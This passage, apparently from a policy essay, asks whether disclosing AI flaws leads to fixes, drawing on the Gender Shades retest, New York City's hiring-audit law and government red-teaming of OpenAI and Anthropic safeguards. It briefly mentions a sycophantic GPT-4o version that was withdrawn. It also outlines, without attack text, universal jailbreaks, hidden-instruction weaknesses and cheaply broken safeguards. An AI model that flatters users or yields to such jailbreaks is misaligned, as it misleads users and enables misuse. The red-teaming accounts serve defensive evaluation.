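At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which had not been named, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women respectively, but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

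The retest shows that companies could fix much of the problem within months. Until then, they could have blamed the errors on poor lighting in photographs of darker-skinned people, which Gender Shades had raised as a possible cause. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that its publication influenced them.

It is harder to say how much Gender Shades influenced the companies it named. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random, but picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades and Amazon because police were using its product. Kairos therefore knew about the problem without being named, and its error rate for darker-skinned women was only about 5.5 percentage points higher than IBM's. Most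 of the contrast between the named and unnamed companies comes from Microsoft and Megvii. IBM took only 66 days to release its new version, so it may already have been working on it.

The companies may also have tailored their improvements to the test. They did not have the photographs, but the paper described them well enough for IBM to assemble a similar set. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own set, counting only answers above a 99% confidence threshold. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% on the original set, so a buyer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly fixed.

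A fix for one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 NIST tested how well 189 face recognition programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the software selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the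 city sets no minimum ratio. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased software, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' posted audits and notices to applicants in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

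An employer that has posted nothing has not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if it replaces human judgement or carries great weight in the decision. Each employer decides whether its own software does. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have put the audit somewhere hard to find, or kept a bad result private.

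When Consumer Reports contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it complied by using such software only for jobs outside New York City, where applicants were still exposed to any flaws in it.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime". Wright and colleagues report that the interviewees from the auditing industry said many, perhaps most, programs on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

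Selective publication could easily produce such results. Suppose 40 of 100 employers use software with a ratio below 0.8. If 2% of those 40 publish their audits and 20% of the other 60 do, an average of 0.8 unfavorable audits and 12 favorable ones will be published. Only about 6% of the published audits would then show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all employers.

The city did little to find out what the silent employers were doing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits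 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified these 32 companies as having published audits, so the department's review left out employers that had disclosed nothing.

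The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and examine audits more closely, but declined to search proactively for violations or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had done little to look for violations.

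Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But enforcement that relies on complaints will still miss violations if applicants don't know that software assessed them.

### Fixes after government testing

Developers of general-purpose models have repaired flaws that government testers reported to them privately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testing began in May 2025, two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three before GPT-5. The testers had access to unreleased safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. They met OpenAI's staff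 roughly once a week. When they found a way around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the testers tried again.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. By then, finding an attack that worked on everything took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before succeeding.

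Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Both tested the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. After the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. It also patched weaknesses involving hidden instructions. An automated system produced another universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said only that it was using the finding to improve its safeguards.

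Testing before release missed two security holes in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access but found them only when it tested the released product. OpenAI then fixed them within a business day.

These accounts show that private reports can lead to quick and sometimes thorough repairs, but not how often they do. OpenAI wrote that "some" of UK AISI's reports led to one kind of fix and "some" to another, so it's unclear whether OpenAI fixed them all. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the total from its biosecurity work with the two companies at "dozens of vulnerabilities", but the companies' posts don't list a repair for each one.

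The institutes' own announcements add little, because both NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts for details of the fixes. A company that chooses its own examples will tend to choose flaws it has repaired. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

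Developers also decide whether this testing happens. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that more companies signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. But according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It could still look for flaws afterward, but by then Anthropic could no longer fix them before customers used the model.

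### The conditions for disclosure to work

Gender Shades had several advantages. It named the companies, tested them all in the same way and led to a repeat test. Its results reached people whose opinion mattered to the companies, and the companies knew how to fix the flaw. There are too few cases to tell how much each advantage contributed, but the other cases give some idea.

Publicly naming a company matters most when it would otherwise have little reason to fix a flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired flaws that government testers had not yet published, because both companies had invited the testers in and wanted to fix what they found. Buyers still need names so they can compare products. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that UK AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, which doesn't help a hospital choose between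 two suppliers.

A disclosure also has to name the company that can fix the flaw. Local Law 144 puts the employer's name on the audit, but most employers lease their software from a vendor, and only the vendor can retrain it. An employer can switch products, and the vendor can then keep selling the same program to others.

The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or the firm may have waited for fixes before publishing, as researchers often do.

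Gender Shades tested every product on the same photographs, so Microsoft's customers could compare its product with IBM's. Local Law 144 gives every auditor the same formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor tests the software alone or the whole hiring process. Employers may also leave out some of their historical data if they say so. So ratios of 0.85 and 0.95 from two employers may measure different things.

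Comparing models also makes it harder for a company to say that nobody could have done better. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested, under identical conditions, four models' safeguards against use in chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

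Comparison isn't always necessary, though. OpenAI didn't need to know how a competitor was doing before it fixed the holes in ChatGPT Agent.

Repeat tests let outsiders check whether a company has fixed a flaw. Without the second test, the public would have had to rely on IBM's own figure of 3.46%. Repeat tests also showed that Google's repair to its medical summaries was limited, because slightly reworded questions brought the summaries back. PIRG's second test of Kumma is one of the few pieces of outside evidence that the toy improved. A company that expects a repeat test has a reason to do more than announce a fix. Part of the original test has to stay secret, or the company can prepare its product for those exact questions.

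Disclosure is more likely to lead to repair when it reaches someone with the power to press for it. Job applicants have very little of that power. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find an audit within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and an applicant who does find one may still need the job. Deployers choosing models don't apply much more pressure, since studies of model cards found almost no link between safety documentation and downloads. By contrast, FoloToy stopped selling Kumma after OpenAI cut off its access to the model, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days once the problem was public.

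The people who can act on a disclosure sometimes take years to do so. Civil liberties groups cited Gender Shades when they urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. Amazon paused these sales in June 2020, after nationwide protests for racial equality, and IBM left the market. The study probably helped the campaign, but the protests seem to have been the more immediate cause.

Disclosure is more likely to lead to repair when a fix is feasible. Face-analysis companies could collect more varied photographs, and OpenAI could close two specific security holes. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, and developers have blocked many individual attacks without ending the problem. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that UK AISI could still get past the safeguards of every one of the more than 30 models it had tested, although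 this was taking longer than before.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability, and tells the developer before the public, only if people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do harm, and a specific fix is feasible. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in another category. When nobody knows how to fix such a problem, disclosure can still help if deployers limit what they use the model for.

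A feasible fix is not enough on its own. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have used defences that their competitors already had. The cases suggest that developers need little outside pressure to make an easy repair they already want to make, but that an expensive or unwelcome repair also depends on most of the other conditions.

### Flaws that nobody measures

One objection to publishing test results is that companies will fix what the tests measure and neglect everything else. New York City's Local Law 144 lends some support to this objection, because the audits it requires cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The first American case over biased hiring software, settled in 2023, concerned a program that automatically rejected older applicants, a bias that an audit under the law would not have tested for.

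The law's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for so few people are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The rule therefore gives the least protection to the groups with the fewest applicants. Auditors could get usable numbers for these groups by pooling data from several employers that use the same program.

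Nobody has to measure human recruiters' ratios either. An applicant who sees that the software's ratio is 0.75 and asks for a human recruiter instead may get one whose ratio is 0.6. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers publish figures for both the software and human recruiters.

There is little evidence that measuring one flaw makes others worse. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that a narrow audit can lead companies to concentrate on the groups and tasks it covers. But the three companies' products became more accurate overall, and there is no sign that the companies dropped work on another bias to fix this one. Before Gender Shades, the high error rates for darker-skinned women were themselves an unmeasured flaw, hidden by good averages.

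The danger is greater when engineers have limited time and buyers choose a model by one published score. Testers can reduce it by changing some of the questions each year and by red-teaming. A regulator could also help by not treating a good score on one kind of bias as proof that a model is fair.

### The fear of being sued

A company that tests its software may create evidence against itself. Wright and colleagues suggest that some employers' lawyers saw less risk in ignoring Local Law 144 than in publishing a low impact ratio, which could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue.

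Staying silent can cost an employer less than disclosing. The law's maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that in full, silence has an expected cost of $27,375 a year. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 would raise its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, publication has an expected cost of $50,000. At a 50% chance of the penalty, silence would cost about $274,000, much more than publication. These probabilities are invented, but they show how weak enforcement and fear of lawsuits reinforce each other.

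Better enforcement would not be enough while employers can decide that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want audits kept in a common repository, where missing ones would be easier to notice, and suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio.

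A safe harbour could reduce the fear of testing, but a broad one would be dangerous, because an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, change nothing and claim immunity from lawsuits by the applicants it had wrongly rejected. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. These would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would not leave a gap in liability.

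Something similar might work for employers. If a company published a bad audit result and then corrected or dropped the software within, say, six months, a court could refuse to accept the audit as evidence against the company. Applicants could still sue on other evidence, and an employer that kept using the software uncorrected would lose the protection. Frontier AI developers may also need such a rule, because lawyers are warning them that the audits Illinois will require could become evidence in court.
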